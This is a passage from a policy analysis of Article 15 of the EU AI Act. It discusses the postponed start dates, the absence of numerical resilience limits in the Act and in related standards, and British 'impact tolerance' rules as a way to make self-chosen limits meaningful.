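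The duties in Article 15 will apply to high-risk systems later than the EU first planned. On 7 May 2026, EU negotiators provisionally agreed to move the start dates from August 2026 to December 2027 for listed uses, such as credit scoring, and from August 2027 to August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The change still needed formal adoption when Shelby wrote in July. Shelby concludes that financial firms cannot put off work on resilience until these dates, because DORA already applies.

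Article 15 of the AI Act affects self-driving cars only indirectly. The Act leaves cars to the EU's vehicle-approval rules, and the European Commission must take the Act's requirements into account when it adds to those rules.

### Who sets the numbers

One objection to Article 15 is that it is too vague to assess. "Appropriate" does not specify how many buses a detector may miss, and "as resilient as possible" sets no limit, because a developer could always add another spare computer. The wording also does not specify how to weigh capacities that conflict. In the water-tank experiment, for example, the penalised network recovered faster than the ordinary one but absorbed less of the disturbance, and either could count as more resilient under Article 15.

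Mishra and colleagues make a milder version of this criticism. Citing COMPL-AI, a project that translates the AI Act into technical terms, they stress the need for practical interpretations and benchmarks. Auditors have not provided these either. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* labels operational resilience "emerging" and does not yet include a working assessment of it.

The law has good reason to avoid numerical limits, since one that suits a bus detector would make no sense for a credit model. Under the AI Act, technical standards are meant to supply the detail, and the Commission is to encourage benchmarks. But the general resilience standards don't set numerical limits either. The draft of ISO/IEC 9837 leaves recovery times to each project, the Pentagon's sample requirements leave them to the sponsor, and FAIREST leaves them to future research. In practice, the company that builds or buys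 the system often chooses the limit it has to meet.

British financial regulation shows how such a limit can still be useful. As Shelby explains, firms must set an "impact tolerance" for each important service, which is the most disruption that would be tolerable, and then show that they can stay within it under severe but plausible scenarios. Firms choose the tolerance themselves, but they can still fail to stay within it. A car maker could do the same with the limits of 50, 70 and 60 buses if it fixed them before testing and let a regulator challenge them. Without that challenge, it could choose limits that its detector already meets.
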